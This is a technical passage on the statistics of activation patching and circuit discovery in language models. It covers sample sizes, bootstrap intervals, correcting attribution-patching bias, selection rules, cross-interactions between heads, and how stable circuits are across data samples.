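When comparing two components, the researcher should score both on the same pairs and compute a confidence interval for the difference. Suppose two heads' mean effects differ by 0.04, and each head's effects have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the effects are uncorrelated, it takes about 313 pairs for the difference to equal two standard errors. If they have a correlation of 0.8, because both heads tend to matter on the same prompts, 63 pairs are enough.

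### How much scores vary between inputs

With n independent pairs, the standard error as a fraction of the mean is the coefficient of variation (CV) divided by √n, so the CV determines how many pairs are needed to reach a given relative precision.

| CV | Pairs for a 10% standard error | Pairs for a 5% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 400 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,600 |

Méloux and colleagues measured the CV for edges in GPT-2 small by patching every edge exactly on each input. The standard deviation of an edge's scores was often close to half their mean, a CV of about 0.5. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. These results are probably for Greater-Than. The paper's text attributes them to IOI, but the plot's caption names Greater-Than, and the IOI results appear separately in an appendix. EAP scores also had consistently higher CVs than exact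 scores on IOI.

They conclude that the signal-to-noise ratio for any given edge is low, which makes it "statistically precarious" to identify stable circuits from a finite sample. For exact scores, this doesn't follow from the CV. The mean can be estimated precisely from enough independent pairs, even if scores vary widely between inputs. Even with a CV of 2, only 1,600 pairs are needed for a standard error of 5% of the mean.

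In the IOI results, EAP scores generally had both a lower mean and a lower standard deviation than exact scores. Their CV was higher because the mean fell proportionally further, so the higher CV is not evidence that EAP simply adds noise to the exact effects. For example, an edge with an exact mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 might have an EAP mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.04. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the EAP mean is slightly smaller than that of the exact mean (0.004 against 0.005), but the EAP mean is 0.07 too low.

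EAP raises the CV, so its bias is more complicated than a constant factor applied to every edge's scores, which would leave both the CV and the ranking unchanged. A researcher who only wants a ranking still needs more pairs with EAP, because a CV of 1 requires four times as many pairs as a CV of 0.5. Méloux and colleagues recommend that future work separate variance caused by the approximation from variance in the effects themselves. Patching a sample of pairs exactly and comparing the results with EAP's scores for the same pairs would do this.

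Even with many independent pairs, the circuit can be unstable if some edges have scores close to the cut-off, so its stability depends on the selection rule as well as the estimates.

### Small means and rare effects

The CV is a bad guide to sample size when μ is close to zero. An edge with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a CV of 20, so estimating its mean to within 5% would take 160,000 pairs. That precision is unnecessary, because 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.02, which is enough to show that the edge falls far below a cut-off of 0.5.

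An estimate of an important component's mean can have a small relative error and still be too imprecise for a decision. If the mean is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.26, 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.026. That is only 5% of the mean, but 100 pairs are still too few to tell whether the mean is above 0.5. If the test is a difference of two standard errors, it would take about 676 pairs. It is therefore more useful to compare the standard error with the distance from the mean to whatever the decision depends on, such as a cut-off or another component's score.

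Rare effects cause a different problem because a small sample can miss them entirely. Suppose a head has an effect of 2 on one pair in ten and no effect on the others. Its mean is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.6, so the CV is 3 and reaching a standard error of 5% of the mean takes 3,600 pairs. In a sample of ten pairs, there is a 35% chance that the head has no effect on any of them. All ten scores would then be zero, as would the standard deviation and both ends of the bootstrap interval, and it would look certain that the head does nothing. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that call software tools, cautions about its own results that an interval of zero width does not imply zero risk, and the same caution applies here.

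Kramár and colleagues found a few real components like this, including some that responded to only one particular name in IOI. They point out that such a component will have a low average importance. A larger sample helps to measure a rare effect, but whether to include the component in the circuit depends on the aim of the study. A plot of the individual scores, or a list of the largest, would at least show that the effect exists.

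### Prompts that share a template

The standard error formula counts every pair as independent evidence. Prompts from one template are not independent if the claim extends to other templates, because they share whatever is peculiar to that wording. With K templates and m prompts from each, the variance of the mean is

Var(μ̂) = τ²/K + ω²/(Km)

where τ is the standard deviation of the template means and ω the standard deviation within a template. Increasing m reduces only the second term.

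Suppose there are 15 templates with 100 prompts each, τ is 0.2 and ω is 0.15. The overall standard deviation is 0.25, so the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.25/√1,500 = 0.006. The correct value is 0.052, eight times as large. The 1,500 prompts contain as much information about the wider population of templates as 23 independent prompts would. Writing a sixteenth template would reduce the standard error more than generating another thousand prompts from the first fifteen.

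If the claim covers only those 15 templates in equal proportions, the differences between them are part of the quantity being estimated and cause no sampling error. The standard error is then 0.15/√1,500 = 0.004. The right formula therefore depends on which distribution the claim is about.

The *cluster bootstrap* handles dependence by resampling whole groups. *PRISM* resamples 19 families of scenarios instead of individual responses, keeping together every language, random seed and condition in a family. *SameFact* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to the same safety facts in different interfaces, computes its main intervals by resampling matched pairs of prompts. It also resamples 43 families of templates and, separately, 51 combinations of template family and context, and recomputes the results with each family left out in turn. The main ordering of the results was stable throughout.

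Neither study averages patching effects as described here, but the same procedure applies directly. It needs a reasonable number of groups. With only two templates, each bootstrap sample contains the first twice, the second twice, or one of each, so the template means can combine in only three ways. Reporting the two means separately is more informative in that case.

### Intervals in recent patching studies

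In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) searched the model Pythia-410M for attention heads that respond to how often two symbols appear in a prompt. Each prompt contains a total of 200 Bs and Cs in one of four arrangements, and each matched pair has one prompt with 150 Bs and one with 50. They resampled unique matched pairs 1,000 times and used the same resampled pairs for the clean, ablated and patched runs, so that each comparison stays within a pair.

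Three of the arrangements, such as all the Bs before all the Cs, allow only one sequence for each count, so the 96 prompts evaluated per count were identical. Li and colleagues did not treat these copies as independent and gave no interval for them. Bootstrapping identical results would have produced an interval of zero width. In the fourth arrangement, the order was random, so the prompts differed. Heads chosen by their method scored 0.039 higher in this arrangement than heads chosen by a simpler ranking, with a 95% interval of 0.015 to 0.065. The advantage was almost as large in two of the fixed arrangements, at 0.030 and 0.031, but each of those figures comes from only one pair of inputs.

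They held the set of heads fixed while resampling, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about which heads to choose. Choosing heads and measuring them on the same data would also introduce bias, because a high score partly reflects luck. If 144 heads all had a true mean of zero and a standard error of 0.05, with independent errors, the highest estimate would average about 0.13. Li and colleagues selected and evaluated heads on separate batches, which removes this bias in the random arrangement. In the fixed arrangements, both batches contain the same pair, so the bias remains.

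They also prove how many pairs a reliable ranking takes. Their theorem concerns each head's direct contribution to the logit difference, but the inequality holds for any average of scores with the same properties. Let H be the number of heads, and let ν be a bound on the spread of the scores that is at least as large as their standard deviation. If the pairs are independent and the scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, then with probability at least 1 − δ every head's estimate is within

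η = ν √(2 ln(2H/δ)/n)

of its true mean. If the heads ranked m and m + 1 have true scores (in absolute value) more than 2η apart, the sample identifies the top m heads exactly.

For the 384 heads of Pythia-410M and δ = 0.05, η is 4.39 ν/√n. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small it is 5.31 ν/√n, a fifth more, because η depends on the logarithm of the number of components. The gap between the scores on either side of the cut-off is the more demanding condition. If ν is 0.25, the guarantee requires about 480 pairs when the two heads nearest the cut-off differ by 0.1, and 48,000 when they differ by 0.01. Scores near a cut-off often differ by less than 0.01, and rare effects violate the assumption about tails.

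In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) study how models that answer questions about images keep track of where objects are. To check their sample size, they compared patching effects from an earlier version of the experiments, which used 50 input pairs per condition, with those from the current version, which generally uses 100. They did this for 132 conditions, using the layer where patching had the largest effect in each. The effect is the probability of the counterfactual answer minus that of the clean answer. Their intervals come from 2,000 bootstrap resamples of input pairs.

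The median change was 0.010. They could test 119 of the 132 conditions, since the other 13 yielded no new pairs. Five tests had a p-value below 0.05, and about six would by chance if nothing had changed. None of the five remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The correction compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05k/119, so a lone significant result would need a p-value below 0.0004. The 95% intervals for the two sample sizes overlapped in 129 of the 132 conditions.

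This is good evidence that 50 pairs were enough for most of their conclusions, but some individual estimates moved a lot. The largest change was 0.234, in an experiment that patched the image tokens of a single object. The median change in that experiment was 0.044 for one model and 0.061 for the other, compared with 0.005 and 0.012 when they patched a whole strip of the image. A difference in probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so its standard error can be as high as 0.14 with 50 pairs. A test that finds no significant change does not show that there was none. The overlapping intervals are also weak evidence, because some of the larger samples include the original 50 pairs.

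Cui and colleagues kept only pairs that the model answered correctly, and both samples came from the same image generators. Doubling the sample could not reveal errors from either choice.

### Verifying the top components and bounding the rest

Exact patching of the components with the highest gradient scores shows which ones the gradient scores overestimated. Kramár and colleagues call this step verification. Patching the top 50 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 pairs takes 5,000 patched runs, while patching all the edges would take more than three million.

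Verification cannot reveal an important component that the gradient placed far down the list. To limit how large such a miss could be, Kramár and colleagues set the top components aside and patch random subsets of the rest. For each run they draw a pair of inputs, include each remaining component in the subset with probability p, patch the whole subset at once, and record the effect on the metric. The estimate for component e is

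Ŝ(e) = (mean effect of subsets containing e) − (mean effect of subsets without e)

If effects are additive, the other components contribute equally to both means on average, so the difference between the means is e's own effect. Every run provides information about every component, so the number of runs does not have to grow in proportion to the number of components.

The other components do add noise. On a single pair, if effects add up exactly, the standard error after m runs is approximately

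√(ΣSⱼ²/m)

where the sum covers all the other components in the pool. Suppose 10,000 components remain and each has an effect of 0.01 in one direction or the other. The sum is 1, so 400 runs give a standard error of 0.05. If ten components with an effect of 1 were still in the pool, the standard error would be 0.17. Setting the top components aside first therefore makes the check much more sensitive.

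The final step turns the estimates into a bound. For each component, a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two means without requiring equal variances, determines whether the data rule out an effect as large as θ. The bound is the smallest θ that the tests rule out for every component. No correction for multiple testing is necessary, because if the pool contains an important component, the procedure can conclude otherwise only if the test on that component errs, and the chance of that is at most the level of the test.

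In the example, the bound after 400 runs would be just under 0.3 even if the gradient had missed nothing, because the largest of 10,000 noisy estimates lies about four standard errors from zero. This bound rules out a miss as large as 0.5 but not one of 0.2, though more runs would tighten it.

Kramár and colleagues applied the check to components outside the top 1,024 in Pythia-12B, at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. On one prompt pair where AtP\* had missed a large component, the check found it reasonably early. On a distribution of prompt pairs where AtP\* had missed no large component, the bound kept falling as they added runs. The check also took much less compute there than verifying 1,024 components on every pair, because each run used a newly drawn pair, so the runs together averaged over the distribution.

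The method's weak point is its assumption that effects add up. Patching a name mover together with its backups can do far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Kramár and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if components don't interact, and that under a simple model of interactions the bias is small and proportional to p, so keeping the subsets small reduces it. The t-test also assumes that effects are roughly normal and unskewed. Kramár and colleagues found this mostly true when they inspected the data, but they suggest a bootstrap test as more reliable if compute allows. The bound applies only to the size of the average effect, so a component does not count as missed if it responds to a single name or if its effects cancel between prompts.

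### Correcting gradient averages

Verification replaces some estimates with exact measurements and leaves the others unchanged. The exact measurements also show how wrong the gradient was, and a researcher can use that to correct averages over pairs without patching them all. Suppose there are gradient scores on N pairs and both kinds of score on n other pairs, all drawn at random from D. Adding the average error to the average gradient score gives

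μ̂ = (1/N) Σ Ŝ + (1/n) Σ (S − Ŝ)

The expected value of this estimate is μ, even if the gradient approximation is biased. Its variance is σ²/N + ρ²/n, where ρ is the standard deviation of the error S − Ŝ. The corrected estimate has lower variance than the average of the n exact scores if the errors vary less than the scores do and N is large.

For the head in the first table, if ρ is 0.1 and the researcher scores 1,000 pairs by gradient and another 53 by both methods, the standard error is 0.017. Doing this for all the heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small takes as much compute as roughly 12,400 forward passes, ignoring the few extra passes for gradients on the 53 pairs. With the same compute, exact patching would cover 78 pairs and give a standard error of 0.034.

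Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, apply this idea in a method called GUIDED-AP. They tested it on the attention heads of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model and task, they made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts, or 32 per prompt, and averaged the errors for each head. They then added this average error, as a correction, to the head's average attribution patching score on 100 new prompts. Heads without an exact measurement kept their uncorrected average.

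Their data confirm that much of the gradient error is bias. After averaging over the 100 prompts, most heads had errors of the same sign. The mean signed error over heads was 81–96% as large as the mean absolute error. It would be near zero if positive and negative errors were balanced. Errors also recurred from prompt to prompt. For heads measured in both halves of the calibration set, the correlations between halves were 0.80 and 0.81 on factual completion and between 0.57 and 0.69 on the other tasks.

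The next table shows how the correction changed the average absolute error of the dataset means.

| Model | Task | Heads with an exact measurement | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Factual completion | 13% | −75% |
| Qwen3-8B | Subject-verb agreement | 23% | −19% |
| Qwen3-8B | IOI | 11% | +5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Factual completion | 18% | −79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Subject-verb agreement | 28% | −25% |
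| Qwen2.5-7B | IOI | 21% | +52% |

The gains on factual completion are large for a method that measured fewer than a fifth of the heads. This is possible when a few heads account for most of the error. Zhang and colleagues found this in a smaller test on GPT-2, where four heads accounted for 80% of the error. They do not consider the gains on agreement established.

The 52% rise on IOI probably comes from how GUIDED-AP chooses which heads to measure. On each calibration prompt, it patches the heads with the largest gradient scores, so a given head gets exact measurements mainly on prompts where its gradient score is high. The head's average error on those prompts, which Zhang and colleagues write as E[error | measured], may differ from its average error overall, E[error].

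For example, suppose a head behaves differently on two equally common types of prompt:

| | Gradient score | Exact effect | Error to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Type 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.1 |

If the head is among the top scores only on type 1, the correction is −0.4 and the corrected average is 0.15. The uncorrected average was wrong by 0.10, and the corrected one is wrong by 0.30. Zhang and colleagues prove that a correction helps only if it has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice its size. This correction has the same sign but is four times the size of the error.

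They call the IOI result "consistent with selection bias" but did not test this directly by repeating it with randomly chosen measurements. Two other results support the explanation. An alternative version, which uses the curvature of the metric to estimate errors for every head on every calibration prompt without selecting any subset to measure, lowered the error on IOI by 33% in Qwen3-8B and 8% in Qwen2.5-7B. But this version also uses a different signal, so selection may not be the only reason for the difference.

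The other result comes from experiments on single prompts, where they patched 256 neurons in a layer and shifted the estimates for the remaining neurons by the median error observed. When they computed the median from the neurons with the largest gradient scores, which do not represent the rest, the shift made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings and almost doubled the error on IOI in Gemma-2-9B. When they set aside 64 of the 256 measurements for a representative sample, drawn equally from high- and low-scoring neurons, the error in that model fell by 17–26% compared with verification alone.

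Random selection avoids the problem but uses many measurements on unimportant cases. A standard compromise from survey sampling is to measure each combination of component and pair with a known probability, which is higher where the gradient score is large. The researcher then divides each observed error by that probability before averaging over all the calibration pairs. In the example, measuring type 1 prompts with probability 0.8 and type 2 with probability 0.2 gives the correct expected correction of −0.1. Every probability must be above zero, so the researcher cannot measure only the combinations with the highest scores.

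Zhang and colleagues also averaged the 1,600 exact measurements directly, without gradient scores. The resulting errors were 5.8 to 14.9 times as large as GUIDED-AP's and larger than those of uncorrected attribution patching. But at least 72% of the heads had no exact measurement and the others were measured on unrepresentative prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that correcting attribution patching beats exact patching on a random sample of pairs.

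The calibration also takes compute. In the paper's projections, where the correction helps, it justifies that compute only for analyses of about 500 to 2,700 prompts. With 100 prompts, using the same compute to verify the top heads was better in every setting. A researcher whose effects have a CV of 0.5 needs only about 100 independent pairs for a 5% standard error, and at that size would do better to patch the leading components exactly.

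## Selecting a circuit from the scores

A score measures how much a component matters, and a selection rule uses the scores to decide which components to include in the circuit. A small change in the scores can change the selected circuit a lot. Even accurate scores don't fully solve the selection problem, because each one measures a single component while the rest of the model runs normally, whereas a circuit has to work with everything outside it patched.

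### Top-k, thresholds and greedy search

In the notation of Méloux and colleagues, where A is the selection rule and Λ its settings, applying the rule to the true means gives the *population circuit*:

C* = A({μ(e)}, Λ)

C* is the circuit that the rule would return with unlimited exact data. Like μ, it depends on the input distribution, the replacement and the metric, but it also depends on A and Λ. The circuit from a real sample, Ĉ = A({μ̂(e)}, Λ), is an estimate of C*.

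A *top-k* rule keeps the k components with the largest absolute scores. A *threshold* rule keeps every component whose absolute score exceeds a set value. If a gradient method halves every score, the top-k circuit stays the same, but the threshold circuit may lose many components. A threshold also lets the circuit's size vary from sample to sample, while top-k always returns k components even if the model uses far fewer.

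Neither rule checks whether the selected edges connect. Take five edges:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| Embeddings → head 1 | 0.9 |
| Head 2 → logits | 0.8 |
| Embeddings → head 3 | 0.7 |
| Head 1 → head 2 | 0.3 |
| Head 3 → logits | 0.2 |

The top three edges don't form a path from the input to the output. Heads 1 and 3 have no outgoing edge in the circuit, and head 2 has no incoming one. Researchers usually prune such dead ends, which here would remove all three edges.

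Hanna and colleagues' *greedy search* avoids most of this by starting at the logits and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. In the example, it adds head 2 → logits, then head 1 → head 2, then embeddings → head 1. These three edges form a complete path, although one of them has the second-lowest score in the table. The search can still leave heads with no incoming edge, so a final step prunes them. When Wu and colleagues used this method with a target of 826 edges on two agreement prompts, pruning left 712 edges for one prompt and 754 for the other.

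Pruning dead ends doesn't change what the circuit computes. Edges outside the circuit carry counterfactual activations, so a head with no incoming edge in the circuit produces its counterfactual output whether or not the circuit includes its outgoing edges. But pruning can make the list of edges much more sensitive to small errors in the scores. With a threshold of 0.25, the example gives the same three-edge path. If sampling error lowers the estimate for head 1 → head 2 from 0.30 to 0.24, that edge drops out and pruning removes the other two, leaving an empty circuit.

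### Why strong components can make a weak set

Suppose a metric gains 2 points if components p, q and t all have their clean outputs, and nothing if any of them is patched. Components r and s each add 1.5 points when clean, regardless of the others. Patching p, q or t alone lowers the metric by 2 points, while patching r or s alone lowers it by 1.5. A rule that keeps the two highest-scoring components therefore keeps two of p, q and t. With everything else patched, the metric is then 0, whereas keeping r and s would give 3.

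Redundancy causes the opposite error. Suppose another metric gains 3 points if either a or b has its clean output, while c adds 1 point and d adds 0.5. Patching a alone doesn't change the metric because b still has its clean output, and the same holds for patching b. The top two components by individual score are therefore c and d, which together score 1.5 of the full model's 4.5 points. The pair a and c would score 4, even though a's individual score is zero.

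Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a general formula for these differences. Let E(C) be the drop in the metric when the researcher patches every component in the set C at once. Then

E(C) = Σ E(M) + Σ xINT(T)

The first sum covers the single components M in C. Averaged over input pairs, each of its terms is μ(M). The second sum covers every subset T of two or more components, and xINT(T) is the *cross-interaction* of that subset. For two components,

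xINT(A, B) = E({A, B}) − E(A) − E(B)

The cross-interaction of A and B is also the amount by which A's effect changes once B is patched. A larger subset's cross-interaction is its joint effect minus the single effects of its members and the cross-interactions of all its smaller subsets. For p, q and t, the single effects add up to 6, each of the three pairs has a cross-interaction of −2, and the triple has one of +2. These add up to 6 − 6 + 2 = 2, the correct joint effect.

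The formula shows how many possible interactions single scores leave out. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets of two or more, and patching one head at a time measures none of their interactions. The formula does not show that these interactions matter in practice, because it also holds for a model in which they are all zero.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured some cross-interactions in GPT-2 small. On IOI, all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have negative cross-interactions. For example, the S-inhibition head L8H6 has an effect of 1.214 and the induction head L5H5 has an effect of 1.082. Their cross-interaction is −0.503, so patching both has an effect of 1.793 rather than the sum of their separate effects, 2.296. A chain would produce this pattern, since patching one link reduces the additional effect of patching the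 other.

Some heads' effects instead grow when all three name movers are patched. The effect of the backup head L10H2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31. Another backup head, L11H2, goes from −0.36 to +0.24, so it changes from harming the task to helping it. But for three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, the effect barely changes, with cross-interactions of at most 0.02 in either direction. A head's resemblance to a name mover is therefore a poor guide to whether it takes over when the name movers are patched.

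The early MLPs in Greater-Than are a similar case. Patching the layer 1 MLP with its average over the counterfactual prompts lowers performance by 0.374 logits, and doing the same in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Patching both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. A cut-off of 0.6 would exclude both MLPs, although patching them together has almost twice the effect that the cut-off requires.

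### The IOI circuit and the heads outside it

The same approach works for whole groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the 26 heads of the published circuit, the other 118 heads, and all 144 together on 1,000 IOI pairs, using three unrelated names in each counterfactual prompt.

| Heads patched | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
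| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Patching every head does less damage than patching the circuit alone, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The cross-interaction between the circuit's heads and the heads outside it is −2.52, larger in magnitude than the whole effect of the outside heads.

Patching these 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help the model there. When the circuit is already patched, patching them raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI is about 3.56, so patching all the heads leaves almost no preference between the names, while patching only the circuit makes the model favour the subject.

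The interactions inside the circuit are harder to see in the totals. The individual effects of the 26 heads add up to 5.66, so their cross-interactions total only −0.91. This total is small because large positive and negative terms partly cancel. For example, L8H6 has a cross-interaction of −0.503 with L5H5 and +0.630 with the negative name mover L10H7. A small gap between the sum of the scores and the joint effect is therefore not evidence that the components act independently.

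### Searching for a set that works together

Researchers can look for a good set directly instead of building one from single scores. The target is then

C_joint = argmin E[D(full model, C)], over circuits C with at most k edges

where D measures the distance between the full model's output and the output of the circuit with everything else patched. GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges have 2^32,491 subsets, so nobody can try them all.

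*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) introduces ACDC, which works backwards from the output and tests one edge at a time. ACDC removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold, and leaves it out of all later tests. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar et al., 2024) introduces Edge Pruning, which instead gives every edge an adjustable weight that mixes its clean and counterfactual activations. Edge Pruning trains all the weights together to preserve the model's output, with a penalty for keeping edges.

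In the example with redundant components, a search like ACDC that tests a first drops it, because removing it doesn't reduce performance. Removing b now reduces performance by 3 points, so b stays. If the search tests b first, it drops b and keeps a. Both orders produce a much better set than the top-2 rule, but the order determines which of the redundant components is kept.

A joint search and top-k selection therefore estimate different things, so their circuits can differ even with unlimited data and no error in either procedure. Searching for a joint target also doesn't guarantee a better circuit in practice, because the shortcuts used in the search can lead to a poor set. Simple gradient scores beat ACDC on two of the three tasks in Syed and colleagues' study.

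Improving the individual scores may not be enough either. Wu and colleagues found that CEAP, despite its stronger theoretical basis, had no consistent advantage over EAP-IG in how closely its circuits matched the full model. They suggest that this is because patching the excluded edges, which heavily alters the model, puts the remaining activations on a different path from the one used to score them in the intact model.

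A compromise is to shortlist components by their scores and measure the interactions within the shortlist. With 50 components, patching every pair takes 1,225 runs for each pair of inputs, which is feasible for a small model. This would reveal two strong components that perform the same function, or two whose joint effect is much greater than the sum of their separate effects. It would still miss redundant components with scores near zero, such as a and b, unless the researcher added them for another reason. Patching the whole shortlist and then rescoring the remaining components would help find these, the way Wang and colleagues found the backup heads.

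### Close calls at the cut-off

Even when individual scores are the right target, sampling error affects which components pass. Suppose a circuit has room for one more edge, and the two candidates have true means of 1.00 and 0.95. Each edge's effects have a standard deviation σ of 0.5, and the correlation between the two edges' effects is ρ. The number of pairs at which the difference in means, Δ, equals two standard errors is

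n = 8σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ²

This comes to 800 pairs if the effects are uncorrelated and 160 if their correlation is 0.8. Estimating either mean to within 10% would take only 25 pairs.

With 100 pairs and uncorrelated effects, the weaker edge gets the higher estimate about 24% of the time, and two researchers who each draw 100 pairs will choose different edges about 36% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, the error rate falls to about 6%. Even then, two researchers using separate samples will often rank edges with closer effects differently unless both samples are large enough.

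If two circuits have k edges each and differ by s substitutions, their Jaccard index is

J = (k − s)/(k + s)

Replacing ten edges in a circuit of 100 gives a Jaccard index of 0.82 between the old and new circuits. If each replacement has a score as close to the original edge's as 0.95 is to 1.00, the two circuits may behave almost identically. Edge lists are least stable where edges have similar scores, so swapping those edges makes little difference to the scores unless losing one disconnects others.

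Researchers can build this uncertainty into the selection rule. Méloux and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who used the bootstrap to improve the selection of edges for faithful circuits. A simple rule of this type keeps an edge only if the lower end of its bootstrap interval is above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and 100 pairs, the interval for the edge at 1.00 starts at about 0.902, so the rule keeps that edge. The interval for the edge at 0.95 starts at about 0.852, so the rule would need about 385 pairs to keep it, even though its true mean is above the threshold.

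The rule avoids edges that passed by luck, but it also drops some that belong. It favours edges with a steady effect over those that matter a lot on a few inputs, because rare effects have wider intervals. It still tests each edge separately, so it doesn't account for redundancy between edges.

### Overlap between samples

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the circuits found by EAP-IG change when the data change, in GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models. When they drew 100 bootstrap samples from a single dataset and found a circuit for each, the average Jaccard index was 0.561. The average was 0.790 when they generated fresh datasets of the same kind and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. They conclude that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the data sample.

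These averages don't cover the same experiments. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, which are very simple, so the last figure includes only IOI and Greater-Than. The next table includes only the five combinations of model and task that all three conditions share. Circuit error is the proportion of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs.

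| Condition | Overlap as published | Overlap, shared combinations | Circuit error, shared combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Fresh datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

On equal terms the bootstrap looks even worse, with two bootstrap samples giving less similar circuits than two fresh datasets. This is surprising because in theory the similarity should be about equal. Given the original dataset, the means of two bootstrap samples of n pairs vary independently with a variance of about s²/n, where s² is the variance within that dataset. The means of two fresh datasets of n pairs vary independently with a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the population variance. s² is close to σ² unless the dataset is small or its effects are rare.

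A difference in dataset size could explain the gap. If the fresh datasets were ten times as large as the original, their means would scatter about a third as much, and fewer edges would cross the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues do not state the sizes, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap this explains.

The circuit errors suggest that the original IOI dataset also differs in some other way. In Llama-3.2-1B, bootstrap circuits for IOI disagree with the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for circuits from fresh datasets. But a circuit from the original dataset without resampling has an error of 65%, so the high error comes from the dataset, or from how the circuits were evaluated on it, and not from the bootstrap. On Greater-Than, the same model's circuits have similar errors in both conditions, 21% and 24%, but the overlap rises from 0.42 to 0.74.

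These results therefore don't show that resampling a dataset disturbs circuits more than replacing it does. A proper comparison would draw the bootstrap samples from one of the fresh datasets and keep n the same. Circuits also changed less on fresh and paraphrased data than some of the paper's claims suggest. Méloux and colleagues write in their lay summary that circuits "changed dramatically" in almost every case, but two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.75 share 86% of their edges.

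### Very small circuits

Many of the circuits in these experiments are tiny, which makes the Jaccard index hard to interpret. Replacing one edge lowers the index to 0.71 in a circuit of six edges, but only to 0.997 in a circuit of 600. For GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, most settings gave a circuit of one edge. Two one-edge circuits can only have an index of 0 or 1, and here the index was 1.00 because every bootstrap sample and every fresh dataset gave the same edge.

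If pruning has removed the dead ends, a one-edge circuit must be the direct connection from the token embeddings to the logits. Its perfect stability is little evidence of how reliably EAP-IG finds mechanisms that involve attention heads. The paper also reports a KL divergence of zero for these circuits, which would mean they reproduce the model's output exactly, but a circuit error of 6–8%, which is puzzling. Leaving out this case lowers the published averages from 0.561 to 0.50 for bootstrap samples and from 0.790 to 0.76 for fresh datasets.

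Differences in size also limit the index, which can be no higher than the smaller circuit's edge count divided by the larger's. Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the procedure with the median circuit among them, using Llama-3.2-1B on IOI. The median circuit had 7 edges, and the version that averages gradients at the clean and counterfactual inputs gave 448. The index for these two circuits was 0.016, or 7/448, which means that the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. Someone who saw only the index would think they had almost nothing in common.

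In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the lowest IOI index was 0.071, between a median circuit with 6 edges and another with 9 that share only one edge. The two circuits do differ, but neither performs the task, and all seven versions gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. Low overlap between unsuccessful circuits is unsurprising and provides little evidence about how much successful ones would differ.

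The seven versions also differ in what they estimate. Some use another gradient approximation for the same effect, while others replace the counterfactual activation with an average, or take the median score instead of the sum. The last two changes alter the population circuit, so the results could differ even with perfect data. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example in GPT-2 small. When the counterfactual prompt has three unrelated names, L5H5 has the second-highest score of all heads. When it swaps the two original names instead, a top-26 rule leaves out L5H5 and the other three induction heads.

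### Reducing the variation between samples

Better scoring can make circuits more stable without more data. To compare CEAP with EAP-IG, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task. They found a circuit from each set and calculated the index for each of the six pairs of circuits, repeating this for a range of circuit sizes in four models (GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B). CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

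This design avoids several of the problems above. The sets are all the same size, both methods have the same target number of edges, and each template has its own circuits, so a change in the mix of templates can't affect the result. But the six indices come from only four circuits, so they are not independent, and their spread is only a rough guide to the uncertainty.

High overlap isn't evidence of accuracy because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a method could score perfectly by returning the same circuit for every dataset and task. They checked for this by measuring how far each circuit's behaviour departed from the full model's, and found that CEAP did about as well as EAP-IG. In GPT-2 XL, CEAP matched the model with fewer edges on nearly all the agreement templates, but the results for IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive.

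They attribute the extra stability to CEAP ranking edges better, and describe EAP-IG as a noisy version of CEAP. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because a score with a large but constant bias would also give stable circuits. Measuring the top edges exactly in a few of the samples would show whether CEAP's circuits are closer to the population circuit or only closer to one another.

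### Instability and non-identifiability

As the sample size n grows, the estimates converge, and the top-k rule eventually returns the same circuit every time unless two scores at the cut-off are exactly equal. That circuit is C* if the scores come from exact patching. If they come from a biased approximation, it is the circuit that the rule would choose from the biased means.

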